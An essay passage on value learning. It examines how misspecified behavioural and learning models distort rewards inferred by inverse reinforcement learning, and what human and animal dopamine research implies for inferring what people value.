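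## Does the wrong learning model yield the wrong values?

Byrnes and Millidge can leave most disputes about dopamine open because they are asking what to build into an AI. Someone trying to infer what a particular person values can leave fewer of them open, because they have to interpret the person's behavior, and perhaps some brain recordings, using a model of how that person learns. A rough model is enough if small mistakes in it lead to only small mistakes about the person's values, but if they lead to large ones, the neuroscientists' disagreements matter a great deal for alignment.

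### From choices to rewards

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers rewards from behaviour. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Ng and Russell, whose 2000 paper was one of the first on the problem, wanted to use IRL to model how people and animals learn and to give artificial agents a reward function that would make them behave well. They also expected a reward function to describe behaviour much more compactly than a list of what someone does in every situation.

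Every method of this kind needs a behavioural model, which specifies how rewards lead to actions. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list the three most common. Under optimality, people always take the best action. Under maximum causal entropy, they seek reward while keeping their behaviour as random as possible. Under Boltzmann rationality, they choose better actions more often:

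P(a) ∝ exp(βQ(a))

Here Q(a) is the total future reward that follows from action a, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option.

Suppose a smoker passes a shop on ten days and buys cigarettes on nine of them. The odds of buying are 9 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 9 is about 2.2. If β is 1, an observer would infer that buying is worth about 2.2 more to the smoker than walking past. Now suppose that the sight of the shop also triggers an urge, which adds 3 to the score for buying without making the cigarettes worth any more to the smoker. An observer who accounts for the urge would infer from the same choices that buying is worth about 0.8 less than walking past.

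### Goals and mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no amount of data can show which of these two models is right. They assume that an observer already knows exactly what a person would do in every situation. The observer then has to split this behaviour into a reward function and a "planner", which turns rewards into actions and contains all of the person's biases.

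Any reward function can fit a person's behaviour, because the observer can pair it with a planner that produces that behaviour whatever the rewards are. Choosing the wrong one could lead to high regret, which is the reward an agent loses by not taking the best course. Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a result from Everitt and colleagues that, whatever an AI does, some reward function fits the person's behaviour and gives the AI at least half the worst possible regret.

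Scientists usually deal with this sort of problem by preferring simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. Any acceptable explanation has to reproduce the person's behaviour, so it can't be much simpler than the behaviour itself. Unfortunately, three absurd explanations come close to that minimum:

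- The person wants nothing, and the planner simply outputs what they do.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do at each moment, and always succeeds.
- The person wants to avoid doing exactly what they do, and always fails.

Simplicity also can't rule out the reverse of the sensible explanation. If an observer reverses every reward and also reverses the planner, the behaviour stays the same and the program needs only one extra instruction. Under this reversed explanation, the smoker wants to be ill, and each attempt to quit is a failed attempt to smoke more.

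Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible explanation is probably longer than the absurd ones, because it has to contain a lot of detail about human bias. For example, people will pay more or less for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security number, and this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Opinions about what counts as irrational also differ between cultures. In a 1974 study, some people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument for the other side.

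The proof's conclusion depends on the programming language, since the language determines how long each program is. Someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest, but only if they already knew that explanation. Watching the person in more environments doesn't help an observer who is unsure which behavioural model to use. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites a proof from 2022 that sufficiently different environments can make inferred rewards usable in new ones, even if the observer can't identify the rewards completely, but this only helps if the observer's behavioural model is right.

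People judge each other's goals and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. One such assumption might be that regret usually indicates a mistake.

Brain recordings contain evidence about the planner that behaviour lacks, but they don't rule out the mirror-image interpretation. A burst of dopamine after juice is equally consistent with an animal that likes juice and whose neurons signal "better than expected", and with one that hates juice and whose neurons signal "worse than expected". Neuroscientists reject the second interpretation because they assume that animals generally approach what they like. This is also a normative assumption, which hardly anyone would dispute for a thirsty monkey but which is much more doubtful for a smoker.

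### How far a wrong model can mislead

A normative assumption doesn't need to be perfect if small errors in it have small effects. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) gives reason for both worry and hope.

The worrying result applies to any task with a continuous range of actions. For any assumed model and any set of observations, there could be a person whose behaviour is as close to the model as we like, but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible. Hong and colleagues construct such people by making them depart from the model at exactly the actions that the observer happens to see. In one example, people with a particular extreme preference give a billion times more weight than the model expects to a tiny range of actions around the one observed. An observer who trusted the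 model would misread these people, though one who knew about the quirk would recognise them at once. Hong and colleagues think that such people are unlikely to exist.

The hopeful result needs a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, it means that if someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making the chocolate more rewarding never makes them switch to vanilla. Under this condition,

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × D

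where D measures how far the person's behaviour differs from the model in the situations the person actually encounters, and c measures how strongly the condition holds. As the model improves and D shrinks to zero, so does the error.

The guarantee is less useful when the model is only roughly right. Hong and colleagues also derive a limit on D for an observer who has the wrong discount factor:

D ≤ 2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × |γ₁ − γ₂| / ((1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂))

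With five actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.90 and 0.89, this limit is about 9. But a model that chooses among the five actions at random never has a D above 1.6. The formula therefore shows that the error eventually disappears, but it barely constrains the error's size when the discount factor is off by 0.01.

Hong and colleagues' simulations were more encouraging. In three small grid worlds, where a move went astray 30% of the time, simulated people either underestimated this risk or were too short-sighted. In both cases, the error in the inferred reward grew less than proportionally as behaviour moved away from the assumed model. Hong and colleagues then asked ten people to play Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The inferred reward steadily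 improved as the assumed model shifted from a near-perfect pilot towards a copy of the players' behaviour. However, the only unknown part of the reward was one number, the pad's horizontal position, whereas an observer of human values would have to infer many.

Skalse and Abate proved which errors each behavioural model tolerates. The optimality model tolerates none. If the observer only wants to know the best course of action, the Boltzmann model gives the right answer whenever the best action in each situation is also the person's most likely action, however strangely they behave otherwise. If the observer wants to rank every course of action correctly, the Boltzmann model tolerates only a wrong value of β. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this mistake is harmless because it multiplies all the rewards by the same number, which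 leaves their order unchanged.

The smoker in the example fails the Boltzmann model's test because they buy cigarettes on most days, even though walking past is better for them. An observer could use a crude model for someone who slips occasionally, but not for someone who usually gives in to the habit.

A follow-up paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), measures how wrong the inferred reward function can be. On its scale, 0 means that two reward functions rank all behaviors the same way, and 0.5 means that they have almost nothing in common. If an observer is even slightly wrong about the discount factor or about how actions affect the world, the common models can't guarantee an error below 0.5.

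Very different reward functions can produce the same behaviour under one discount factor but not under another. Suppose an observer assumes that a person's discount factor is 0.90, and infers a reward function that adds 900 for entering a café and subtracts 1,000 for leaving it one step later. At 0.90, the later penalty is equivalent to losing 900 now, so the two cancel out and don't affect how attractive the visit is. But if the person's discount factor is really 0.91, the penalty is equivalent to losing 910 now. An AI that used the inferred rewards with the right discount factor would then add a net loss of 10 to every visit. If the right discount factor were 0.89, it would add a net gain of 10.

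This trick has a name, potential shaping. It works for any function Φ that assigns a number to each situation:

new reward = old reward + γΦ(next) − Φ(now)

The estimates of a mouse's discount factor mentioned earlier, about 0.53 and 0.9 per second, differ by far more than 0.01. Skalse and Abate note that estimates for people also vary widely.

These are worst-case results. As Skalse and Abate acknowledge, a single pair of reward functions is enough to break the guarantee, even if the inference works well for most others. Few people have rewards as extreme as 900 for entering a café and −1,000 for leaving it. An observer who ruled out such rewards in advance might avoid the problem, as long as they didn't also rule out the true reward.

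The two groups also disagree partly because they measure errors differently. Someone who barely prefers tea and someone who barely prefers coffee behave almost identically, so an observer could confuse them. This error is tiny by Hong and colleagues' measure, because the rewards are almost the same size, but as large as possible by Skalse and Abate's, because the preferences are opposite. Hong and colleagues' measure is better for an assistant making someone a drink, since neither person would much mind getting the wrong one. But the café example shows that a small error in the model can sometimes do harm. On balance, IRL with a roughly correct model seems safe when the observer has a short list of plausible rewards, and unsafe when any reward function is allowed.

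A model of the wrong kind is more dangerous than one that is slightly inaccurate. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes an observer inferring the rewards of simulated people with various kinds of irrationality. The irrationality made a modest difference to the inferred rewards when the observer knew its kind, but the inferences were much worse when the observer assumed Boltzmann rationality for everyone. In one example, a person in a grid world could see only four steps ahead, so they went to a nearby reward at the bottom and never considered a better one at the top. An observer who assumed normal foresight would conclude that the bottom reward was about as good as the top one.

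### Learners, drivers and doctors

Most IRL methods assume that a person's behaviour stays the same, but people are often still learning what they like. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, give the example of a service that recommends films to someone still trying out genres. They compare two assumptions about how such a person learns.

The weaker assumption is that the average reward the person loses per choice shrinks towards zero. The observer can then find the person's favourite option with hardly any theory, by predicting that it is whatever they chose last. But no method is guaranteed to recover how much the person likes each option. Someone who ends up always watching thrillers might like them slightly more than comedies or much more, and would make the same choices either way.

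The stronger assumption is that the person follows the Boltzmann rule using estimates that gradually approach the true rewards. Even a viewer whose estimates have settled then watches an occasional comedy, and how often this happens shows how close the two genres are in reward. The observer can recover the rewards by averaging past choices, if β is known and the total of the rewards is fixed. So a detailed learning model matters little for finding out what someone likes best, but a lot for finding out how much they would give up to get it.

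Some of the most misleading errors come from wrong assumptions about attention rather than learning. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) considers drivers who must avoid cones and parked cars on a road with patches of ice. People can't attend to everything at once, so they may drive over ice they failed to notice. Standard IRL assumes they noticed it, and can explain their route only by adding a reward for driving on ice.

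The opposite problem can arise with doctors, who may know more than the observer. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that medical records often omit things the doctor saw. A sensible treatment can then look like a mistake, and the inferred rewards may be misleading. Their method finds the smallest change to the records that would make the doctor's choices look optimal. If a small change is enough, missing information is a plausible explanation for the apparent mistakes.

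An observer could settle every dispute about dopamine and still make both of these mistakes.

### Recovering rewards from prediction errors

Mineault and colleagues suggest avoiding some of these problems by estimating rewards from dopamine. Their proposal relies on the rearranged temporal-difference (TD) equation given at the start:

r = δ + V(now) − γV(next)

Once an animal fully predicts a drop of juice, the prediction error δ is 0 whether the juice is worth 1 or 10, so all the information about its worth is in the value estimate V. An experimenter can measure that estimate by withholding the juice. If no other reward is due, δ is then −V(now).

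The observer's value estimates will contain errors. If the estimate for each situation is too high by an amount e, the inferred reward is

inferred r = r + e(now) − γe(next)

This is potential shaping again, with Φ equal to −e, so under the right conditions a wrong value estimate changes the inferred rewards but not which course of action looks best. For instance, if a mouse values an odour at 5 and the observer estimates that value at 4, the observer will wrongly credit the odour with a reward of 1 and give the water that follows 1 too little, but the total will be correct. Even an observer who made the crude mistake of treating δ itself as the reward would still rank whole courses of action correctly.

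The conditions are demanding. The observer needs the right discount factor, for the same reason as in the café example. The animal's predictions have to stay the same throughout the recording. The observer also needs to see the prediction errors that follow both good and bad actions, and a well-trained animal rarely takes bad ones. Even then, the list of individual rewards will be wrong. An AI that planned with the whole list would choose well for the mouse, but a person reading the list would think the mouse enjoyed the smell.

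### One recording, four interpretations

The four accounts of dopamine can disagree about the same recording. The invented recording below comes from a single dopamine neuron in a mouse that has learned about two odours while thirsty. Odour A always came before 4 microlitres (µL) of water, and odour B came before either 2 or 6 µL with equal probability. The observer has calibrated the neuron so that, in a thirsty mouse, an unexpected 1 µL drop produces a response of 1 and counts as a reward of 1. Nothing follows the water, and delays are too short to matter.

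The distributional observer knows that this neuron is optimistic, with a τ of 0.75, and so predicts 5 after odour B. The observer who believes there are several types of reward knows that the mouse's need for water falls to a quarter once it has drunk enough.

| Event | Response | Single error | Distributional | Several reward types | ANCCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thirsty mouse gets the usual 4 µL after odour A | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | Cause already known |
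| Thirsty mouse gets a drop of unrecorded size after odour B | 0 | 4 | 5 | 4 | Cause already known |
| Full mouse gets the usual 4 µL after odour A | 0 | 4 | 4 | 1 | Cause already known |
| Mouse hears a loud noise without warning | +2 | 2 | 2 | Depends on what the neuron tracks | Cause worth finding |

The neuron doesn't respond to any of the three drops, yet the inferred rewards range from 1 to 5. All the variation comes from the predictions each observer adds.

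The three models that use prediction errors give the same result for the first drop. It is certain, familiar and wanted, so the extra detail makes no difference. For the second drop, the single-error observer is wrong because it assumes that the neuron expects the average. Recording more neurons would fix this. If the drop is really 5 µL, a pessimistic neuron that expects 3 would respond with +2, a neutral one that expects 4 with +1, and the optimistic one with 0. An observer who assumed that all three expected 4 would infer rewards of 6, 5 and 4, which average to the correct 5.

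Averaging doesn't help with the third drop, because every neuron in a mouse that has drunk its fill predicts the reward correctly. The observer has to know that the mouse's need has changed, but it could learn this without a brain recording, by watching the mouse walk away from the water.

The observers disagree most seriously about the noise. The single-error and distributional observers both conclude that the mouse likes it as much as 2 µL of water. An observer who allows for different signals would first ask whether the neuron responds to threats, as neurons that project to the tail of the striatum do. Under ANCCR, the response shows only that the causes of the noise are worth learning, and the noise could be good or bad. ANCCR gives no figure for any of the four rewards without further assumptions, so an observer who accepted it would need other evidence of what the mouse likes and dislikes.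 Here too, behaviour could settle the matter, if the mouse ran away from the noise.

### IRL with brain data

Few researchers have combined IRL with brain recordings. Mineault and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Tan and colleagues, which estimated a reward function from activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, and a preliminary study of the brain's reward circuit during a driving task. They warn that IRL still works only for small problems, under assumptions that probably don't hold.

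Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) matches the average returns of the expert it learns from, so it can't distinguish between two rewards with the same average but different spreads. Wu, Zhao and Wu (2025), in *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare the whole distribution of returns. Their method looks for rewards under which the expert's behaviour is at least as likely as the learner's to exceed any given total return. They applied it to mouse behaviour and compared the results with dopamine recordings.

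Part of their motivation is that dopamine signals vary a lot from trial to trial, which suggests to them that the underlying reward varies too. But if dopamine is a prediction error, it will vary even when the reward is constant, because the animal's expectations change. A match between inferred rewards and dopamine could therefore mean either that the method had found the mouse's rewards or that both measures rose when something surprising happened.

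*Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) describes a method for recovering rewards that change over time. The method estimates how strongly an animal tends towards each kind of behaviour, then subtracts the discounted value of the situations that follow. This correction is needed because animals act partly for later rewards, and the dopamine equation requires it for the same reason. The researchers tested the method in simulations with known rewards before applying it to mice running through a maze.

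Real animals with known rewards would provide a better test. An experimenter could set how much food or water each action brings, hide those amounts from the analysts, and see whether the analysts could recover them from behaviour and dopamine measurements together. Nobody seems to have published such a test for the competing accounts of dopamine.

### Measuring the cost of a simple model

The worked example suggests that such a test should focus on cases where the models disagree. The models that use prediction errors mostly agree when an animal has learned a task, the outcomes are certain, and its needs stay the same. They disagree when its needs change or when it faces a gamble. They also disagree with ANCCR about rare rewards because, under ANCCR, an animal learns more from each one.

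Unlearning is another likely source of error. Suppose a mouse begins to lick at a tone once its prediction of reward reaches 0.5, and the observer assumes a fixed learning rate of 0.1. If the mouse needs seven rewards to start licking, the observer will infer a reward value of about 0.96. Suppose the tone then stops predicting the reward until the mouse stops licking, and when the reward returns, the mouse relearns in three trials. The observer will now infer a value of about 1.85 and conclude that the mouse likes the reward almost twice as much as before, when the mouse relearned faster only because it remembered what it had learned earlier.

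An experiment could measure how much such mistakes distort estimates of what an animal values. Mice would choose between a port that gives water and one that gives food pellets while researchers recorded from many dopamine neurons. Experimenters control the size of a drop but not how much a mouse enjoys it, so they would first measure how much water each mouse treats as equal to one pellet. Without knowing those amounts, analysts would then fit each of the four models to data from an initial period in which nothing changed. They would have to decide in advance which situations the mouse distinguishes, to meet Namboodiri's complaint about flexible states.

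The experimenters would then change one thing at a time. They would let the mice drink their fill, replace a guaranteed reward with a gamble of the same average size, spread the rewards ten times further apart, and finally stop one reward and bring it back. After each change, every model would recommend a port. Each model's score would be the reward a mouse would lose by following that recommendation instead of choosing the best port.

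Errors that don't affect a decision don't count toward this measure. Suppose a full mouse values the usual drop of water at 1 and a pellet at 3. An observer using the simple single-error model still values the drop at 4, and so would recommend water, which is worth 2 less to the mouse than the pellet. If the mouse is full for one choice in twenty, the average loss from using the simple model is only 0.1 per choice. Researchers could compare that loss with the cost of building the richer model.

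As a control, each model should also make recommendations from behaviour alone, to show whether the recordings add anything. A second control should be a single-error model with one extra term for the animal's current need. If that term removed most of the loss, modelling every type of dopamine neuron would be hard to justify.

A similar experiment with people, using juice or small sums of money, could show which learning model best recovers how much a participant likes juice. But the experimenters couldn't set how much a participant cares about honesty or health. They could check a model's estimates of those values only against what the participant said and did, so they would face Armstrong and Mindermann's problem again.

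## Does dopamine track what people value?

An experiment showing which learning model best recovers a mouse's preference for water would help us understand human values only if dopamine works in people much as it does in mice and its signals are related to what people care about. Researchers have begun to test the first condition directly, with mixed results. The evidence on the second is older and mostly discouraging.

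### From thirsty mice to people

Nearly all the detailed evidence about dopamine comes from thirsty mice working for drops of water or sugar water. These experiments make it easy to equate dopamine with value, because the experimenter makes the mouse need one thing above all, the reward arrives within seconds, and, as far as anyone can tell, the mouse has no wish to want water less. A smoker who wants to quit has competing goals, must wait much longer for many of the benefits of quitting, and wishes to want cigarettes less.

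Brain scans of people show activity in the striatum that resembles prediction errors, but the scans measure blood oxygen, which can't be traced to a single chemical messenger. To measure dopamine itself, researchers have mostly relied on patients having brain surgery. Surgeons treating Parkinson's disease or essential tremor, a disorder that causes shaking, implant stimulating electrodes while the patient is awake, and they can first insert a carbon fibre along the same path. While the patient plays a game, researchers rapidly vary the voltage on the fibre and measure the current. A statistical model trained on known chemical mixtures then uses the current to estimate the nearby dopamine level ten times a second.

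### Bets, losses and unfair offers

Early recordings from single neurons in patients were much like those from Schultz's monkeys. According to HealthDay's *Substantia Nigra Shows Role in Reinforcement Learning*, neurons in the substantia nigra fired more after unexpected financial gains than after unexpected losses, but their firing did not differ when the patient expected the outcome.

In *Subsecond dopamine fluctuations in human striatum encode superposed error signals*, Kishida, Saez and colleagues (2016) reported a more surprising result from measuring dopamine release in 17 people with Parkinson's disease. On each trial, participants bet a share of their money on a market, and its price then rose or fell. Dopamine in the striatum followed a mixture of the reward prediction error and a counterfactual error, rather than the reward prediction error alone. The counterfactual error measures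 how much better or worse things could have gone.

In a simplified example, suppose each player has $100, the price rises by 10%, and the signal is the player's gain minus the extra gain that a full bet would have brought. A player who bet $90 gains $9 and misses $1, so the signal is +8. A player who bet $20 gains $2 and misses $8, so the signal is −6. If the price falls by 10% instead, the player who bet $20 loses $2 but avoids losing $8 more, so the signal is +6. An observer who treated dopamine as a plain reward prediction error would take this positive signal to mean that the player enjoys losing money.

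Kishida and colleagues suggested that the mixture matches how people should feel, in this example regret at the missed gain and relief at the avoided loss. *An efficiency framework for valence processing systems inspired by soft cross-wiring* (Montague, Kishida and colleagues, 2016) proposes a less ambitious explanation, in which the counterfactual part comes from a paired system suited to predicting unpleasant events. But Parkinson's disease kills dopamine neurons, so the surviving ones may not behave normally. PsychiatryOnline reports that Read Montague acknowledged this problem but expected similar results in healthy people because the disease leaves decision-making largely intact.

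People with essential tremor provide a better test because doctors don't think the condition disrupts the dopamine system. *Sub-second fluctuations in extracellular dopamine encode reward and punishment prediction errors* (Sands, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) reports dopamine recordings from three people with essential tremor, taken in the caudate, part of the upper striatum. The patients learned which symbols were likely to win them a dollar and which were likely to lose them one. Dopamine reliably distinguished positive from negative temporal-difference (TD) errors on trials with possible gains, but not on trials with possible losses or across all trials combined.

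The researchers then tried a model that learns about gains and losses separately. Suppose an option wins $1 half the time and loses $1 half the time. A simple TD learner gives it a value of 0. The two-part model predicts an average gain of 50 cents and an average loss of 50 cents, so a win produces two errors, one for 50 cents more gain than predicted and one for 50 cents less loss. When errors were calculated with this model, dopamine was also lower when a loss was worse than expected, though this difference appeared 400 to 600 milliseconds after the event, later than the difference for gains. The model also fitted the choices of 42 healthy adults better than the simple one did. The dopamine result is less certain, because the analysis treats more than 1,100 prediction errors from three brains as separate observations, and some of the differences were only just significant.

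People also care about things that no mouse experiment includes, such as fairness. In *Dopamine and serotonin in human substantia nigra track social context* (Batten, Bang and colleagues, 2024), four people with Parkinson's disease played the ultimatum game during each of two operations. A proposer offers a split of $20, and the player either accepts it or rejects it, which leaves both with nothing. The patients accepted 75% of the offers they thought came from a computer but 50% of those they thought came from people, although the amounts were the same.

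Overall dopamine was higher when patients played with people than with the computer, but it did not differ between offers they accepted and offers they rejected. Short-term changes in dopamine followed the difference between each offer and the previous one, while serotonin, another chemical messenger, followed the size of the current offer. Someone with only the dopamine recording could therefore have told that an offer was better than the last, but not whether the patient thought it was good enough to accept. Novelty might have raised dopamine in the games with people, because each human proposer had a new name and face while the computer looked the same every time.

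### Recordings from 2025 and 2026

Recent work strengthens the doubts about using patients with Parkinson's disease. *Caudate serotonin signaling during social exchange distinguishes essential tremor and Parkinson’s disease* (Hartle, Kishida and colleagues, 2025) compared people with the two conditions in a similar game. According to a summary by Particle.news, unexpected offers made dopamine rise and serotonin fall in people with essential tremor, but not in those with Parkinson's disease. If so, even a perfect measurement in someone with Parkinson's disease could mislead researchers about healthy brains.

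Researchers have also used single-neuron recordings to study social norms. In *Single neurons in the human substantia nigra encode social learning signals*, Davis, Perl and colleagues (2026) found that probable dopamine neurons tracked whether an offer was better or worse than the norm the player had come to expect. The effect was stronger with human partners than with computers. *Sustained activity of human substantia nigra neurons reflect prior rewards* (2026) reports that, in a simpler gambling task, probable dopamine neurons fired more while patients waited for an outcome if the previous trial had gone well, and that the patients then responded faster.

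*Dynamics of dopamine transients in human olfactory epithelium during reward learning* (Sands, Batten and colleagues, October 2026) reports a way to measure dopamine without surgery, in the smell-sensitive tissue of healthy people's noses. Over repeated trials with drinks or money, the peak in dopamine moved from the reward to the cue that predicted it. In the money game, the pattern adjusted quickly when the amount or timing of the reward changed without warning. A TD error should behave this way, but it is not yet clear how closely dopamine in the nose follows dopamine in the striatum.

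In the human data, a single reward prediction error can explain the results from the nose and the neurons that responded to unexpected gains, but not the mixed signal in the betting game or the separate errors for losses. The latter two findings favour the view that dopamine carries several signals, but they don't show that different neurons carry them, because the carbon fibre measures combined release from many cells.

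For the same reason, the measurements of release can't test the distributional account, which depends on differences between individual neurons given the same range of rewards. They also don't distinguish TD learning from ANCCR, the retrospective model, since both predict that the dopamine response will shift from a reward to its cue. Giving healthy volunteers sips of juice at random moments, as Jeong and colleagues did with mice and sugar water, would better distinguish the two models.

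### Wanting and liking

None of these recordings measured how much people enjoyed what they won. Batten and colleagues asked patients how they felt on about a third of the trials, but the answers did not vary with the offer or the partner. Kenneth Kishida, who led the 2016 study, told GEN that calling dopamine "the pleasure neurotransmitter" is "not the way to think about dopamine". The best evidence that dopamine does not simply signal pleasure comes from research that separates wanting from liking.

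Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson define liking as the pleasure of getting something. Researchers can measure it in rats by watching their faces. Rats lick their lips when they taste sugar and gape when they taste something bitter, much as human babies do. Wanting is the pull that a reward or its cue exerts at a particular moment. Berridge and Robinson put the word in quotation marks to distinguish it from wanting in the everyday sense of having a goal, such as giving up smoking.

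Changing dopamine can alter how hard an animal pursues a reward without altering how much it seems to enjoy it. *When scientists disrupted dopamine in hungry rats, the animals still showed pleasure* (Moran, 2026) describes rats that lost the drive to work for sweet food but still enjoyed it when experimenters put it in their mouths. Peciña and colleagues (2003) found that mutant mice with unusually high levels of dopamine went after a sweet reward more eagerly than normal mice but showed no more signs of pleasure when they tasted it.

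The separation may be less complete in people. In 2019, Ferreri and colleagues gave 27 volunteers a drug that raises dopamine, a drug that blocks it or a placebo before they listened to music. The first drug increased the pleasure they reported and the second reduced it. Music may be a special case, because much of its pleasure comes from anticipation. But the result means the evidence from sugar in rats doesn't settle whether dopamine contributes to every human pleasure.

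Even a perfect measure of liking wouldn't measure what people value. Someone can enjoy heroin and wish never to take it again, or dislike telling a friend the truth and still think it important to do so.

### A cue for salt

The experiment with salt-deprived rats described earlier, which Robinson and Berridge published in 2013, shows how quickly wanting can change. Whenever a lever slid into the cage, the rats got a squirt of a solution almost three times as salty as seawater, so they soon learned to turn away from the lever. After injections that mimicked a lack of salt, they ran to the lever and sniffed and nibbled it. They got no salt during this test, so they couldn't have learned that it now tasted good.

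A cached value can't change in this way. Suppose each squirt was worth −1 during training, so the lever's stored value V is also −1. After the injection, a squirt would be worth +1. But the TD rule changes V only when the rat experiences a prediction error, and with a learning rate of 0.2, the stored value after each new taste would be:

| Tastes of salt since the injection | Stored value of the lever |
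|---|---|
| 0 | −1 |
| 1 | −0.6 |
| 2 | −0.28 |
| 3 | −0.02 |
| 4 | 0.18 |

A TD rat would therefore avoid the lever until its fourth taste of salt, and in a test without salt it would never approach it. Millidge and colleagues proposed separate values for each need, which would avoid this problem.

Berridge's group had proposed a different solution. In 2009, Zhang, Berridge and colleagues added a number κ (kappa) to represent the body's current state. In the version that can turn disgust into desire, the wanting triggered by a cue is

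r + log κ + γV(next)

where r is the reward learned earlier. When κ is 1, its logarithm is 0 and the formula gives the ordinary TD value. If r is −1, nothing follows the squirt, and salt deprivation raises κ to about 7.4, the logarithm is 2 and wanting jumps to +1 without new learning. The formula describes the change but doesn't explain how the brain knows that this lever, and not the one for sugar, should benefit from a shortage of salt. The rat must have stored something about what each lever leads to, as well as how good or bad it was.

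The rats' sudden urge for salt was a better guide to what they needed than their entire history of rewards, so an observer shouldn't dismiss every momentary urge as noise. A smoker's craving during withdrawal can arise just as suddenly, and a model of wanting alone doesn't show which of the two urges an observer should help satisfy.

### Dopamine and immediate behaviour

If dopamine affects wanting as well as learning, an animal's current behaviour is a flawed measure of what it has learned. In standard TD learning, a mouse licks in anticipation because an odour has a high stored value, and dopamine influences the licking only by gradually changing that value. *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning*, a 2026 reanalysis of several mouse experiments, argues that dopamine also has an immediate effect.

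On the last day of training, when the odour's value should have settled, 14 mice still licked more on trials when the odour triggered a larger dopamine response. The average correlation between dopamine and licking was 0.33, so dopamine accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in a mouse's licking. Four other published studies found the same tendency, though its size varied. Licking also increased just after spontaneous bursts of dopamine between trials, when no odour was present.

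These correlations could have other causes. On trials when a mouse smelled the odour more clearly, it might have had both a larger dopamine response and a higher estimate of value. Greater alertness might also have raised every measure at once. The best evidence against these explanations comes from an earlier experiment that silenced dopamine neurons during the odour on a random half of trials. The mice licked less on those trials than on the others. Simulated TD learners reproduced this only if the prediction error itself drove licking, because random silencing lowers the stored value for both kinds of trial equally.

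However, dopamine's immediate effect on licking seems to depend on what else the mouse expects. In another study, stimulating dopamine neurons during an odour that never led to water produced little licking. The spontaneous bursts also stopped reliably predicting licks in mice that had learned that a second odour led to extra water.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a mouse's licks per second equal 2V + 4δ, where V is the odour's stored value and δ is the prediction error when the odour appears. If V is 0.75 and the mouse expects nothing beforehand, δ is also 0.75 and the mouse licks 4.5 times a second. If occasional free water raises the value of waiting to 0.5, δ falls to 0.25 and the mouse licks 2.5 times a second. An observer who assumed that licking was proportional to value would wrongly infer that V had fallen from 0.75 to about 0.42.

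Something similar could affect inferences about people. A cigarette might trigger a stronger urge on a dull afternoon than at a party because it is a bigger improvement on what the smoker expected, even if the stored value of smoking is the same in both places. An observer who averaged over many cigarette purchases would remove random variation in dopamine, but not the effect of a job in which every afternoon is dull. The observer would need to see the smoker in different settings.

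There is little direct evidence yet that dopamine has this immediate effect on people's choices. *Stimulation of the human ventral tegmental area increases strategic betting* describes patients who had electrodes implanted in this area to treat severe headaches, and suggests that activity there can change how people gamble. Much more evidence comes from drugs that millions of people have taken.

### Compulsions caused by dopamine drugs

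Doctors often treat Parkinson's disease with dopamine agonists, such as pramipexole, which activate dopamine receptors directly. In some patients, these drugs cause compulsive gambling, shopping, eating or sexual behaviour. In 2005, Dodd and colleagues described 11 patients with compulsive gambling, all taking an agonist. Seven had started gambling compulsively within three months of reaching their usual dose or raising it.

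Weintraub and colleagues surveyed 3,090 patients in the United States and Canada, and reported in 2010 that 13.6% had at least one such compulsion. Some patients had more than one:

| Compulsion | Share of patients |
|---|---|
| Buying | 5.7% |
| Gambling | 5.0% |
| Binge eating | 4.3% |
| Sexual behaviour | 3.5% |

In the survey, 17.1% of patients taking an agonist had a compulsion, compared with 6.9% of the rest. A survey at a single moment misses people whose problems come later or have already ended. Corvol and colleagues followed patients over time and estimated in 2018 that about 52% of those who had ever taken an agonist developed a compulsion within five years, compared with about 12% of those who had never taken one.

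The disease itself is probably not the main cause. In 2013, Weintraub and colleagues found that newly diagnosed patients who had not taken medication reported these symptoms about as often as healthy people. In Corvol's study, the compulsions gradually disappeared after patients stopped taking agonists.

These patients pose a serious problem for anyone inferring values from behaviour. A man who had never cared about gambling might lose his savings within a year of starting a new prescription, and someone applying inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to his behaviour would infer that he had come to value gambling very highly. Many patients are horrified by what they did and regard it as something the drug did to them. Others hide the behaviour, or enjoy it and see no problem, and the surveys don't show how many fall into each group.

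The accounts of dopamine suggest two explanations for what goes wrong. One is faulty learning. An agonist keeps activating D2 receptors even when dopamine dips after a loss, so the gambler may learn from wins but not from losses and come to overestimate the game. The other is excessive wanting, in which the gambler knows the odds but is drawn more strongly to the slot machine's lights. In 2006, Evans and colleagues scanned patients who were taking too much levodopa, another Parkinson's drug, which the brain converts into dopamine. A dose released more dopamine in the ventral striatum of these patients than in other patients, and the amount was related to how much they wanted the drug but not to how much they liked it.

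This favours the second explanation for compulsive drug use, though both could contribute to gambling. An assistant trying to help should determine which explanation applies, because showing the patient a record of his losses might correct a faulty estimate but would do little about an urge he already knows is irrational.

### Evidence about how values are acquired

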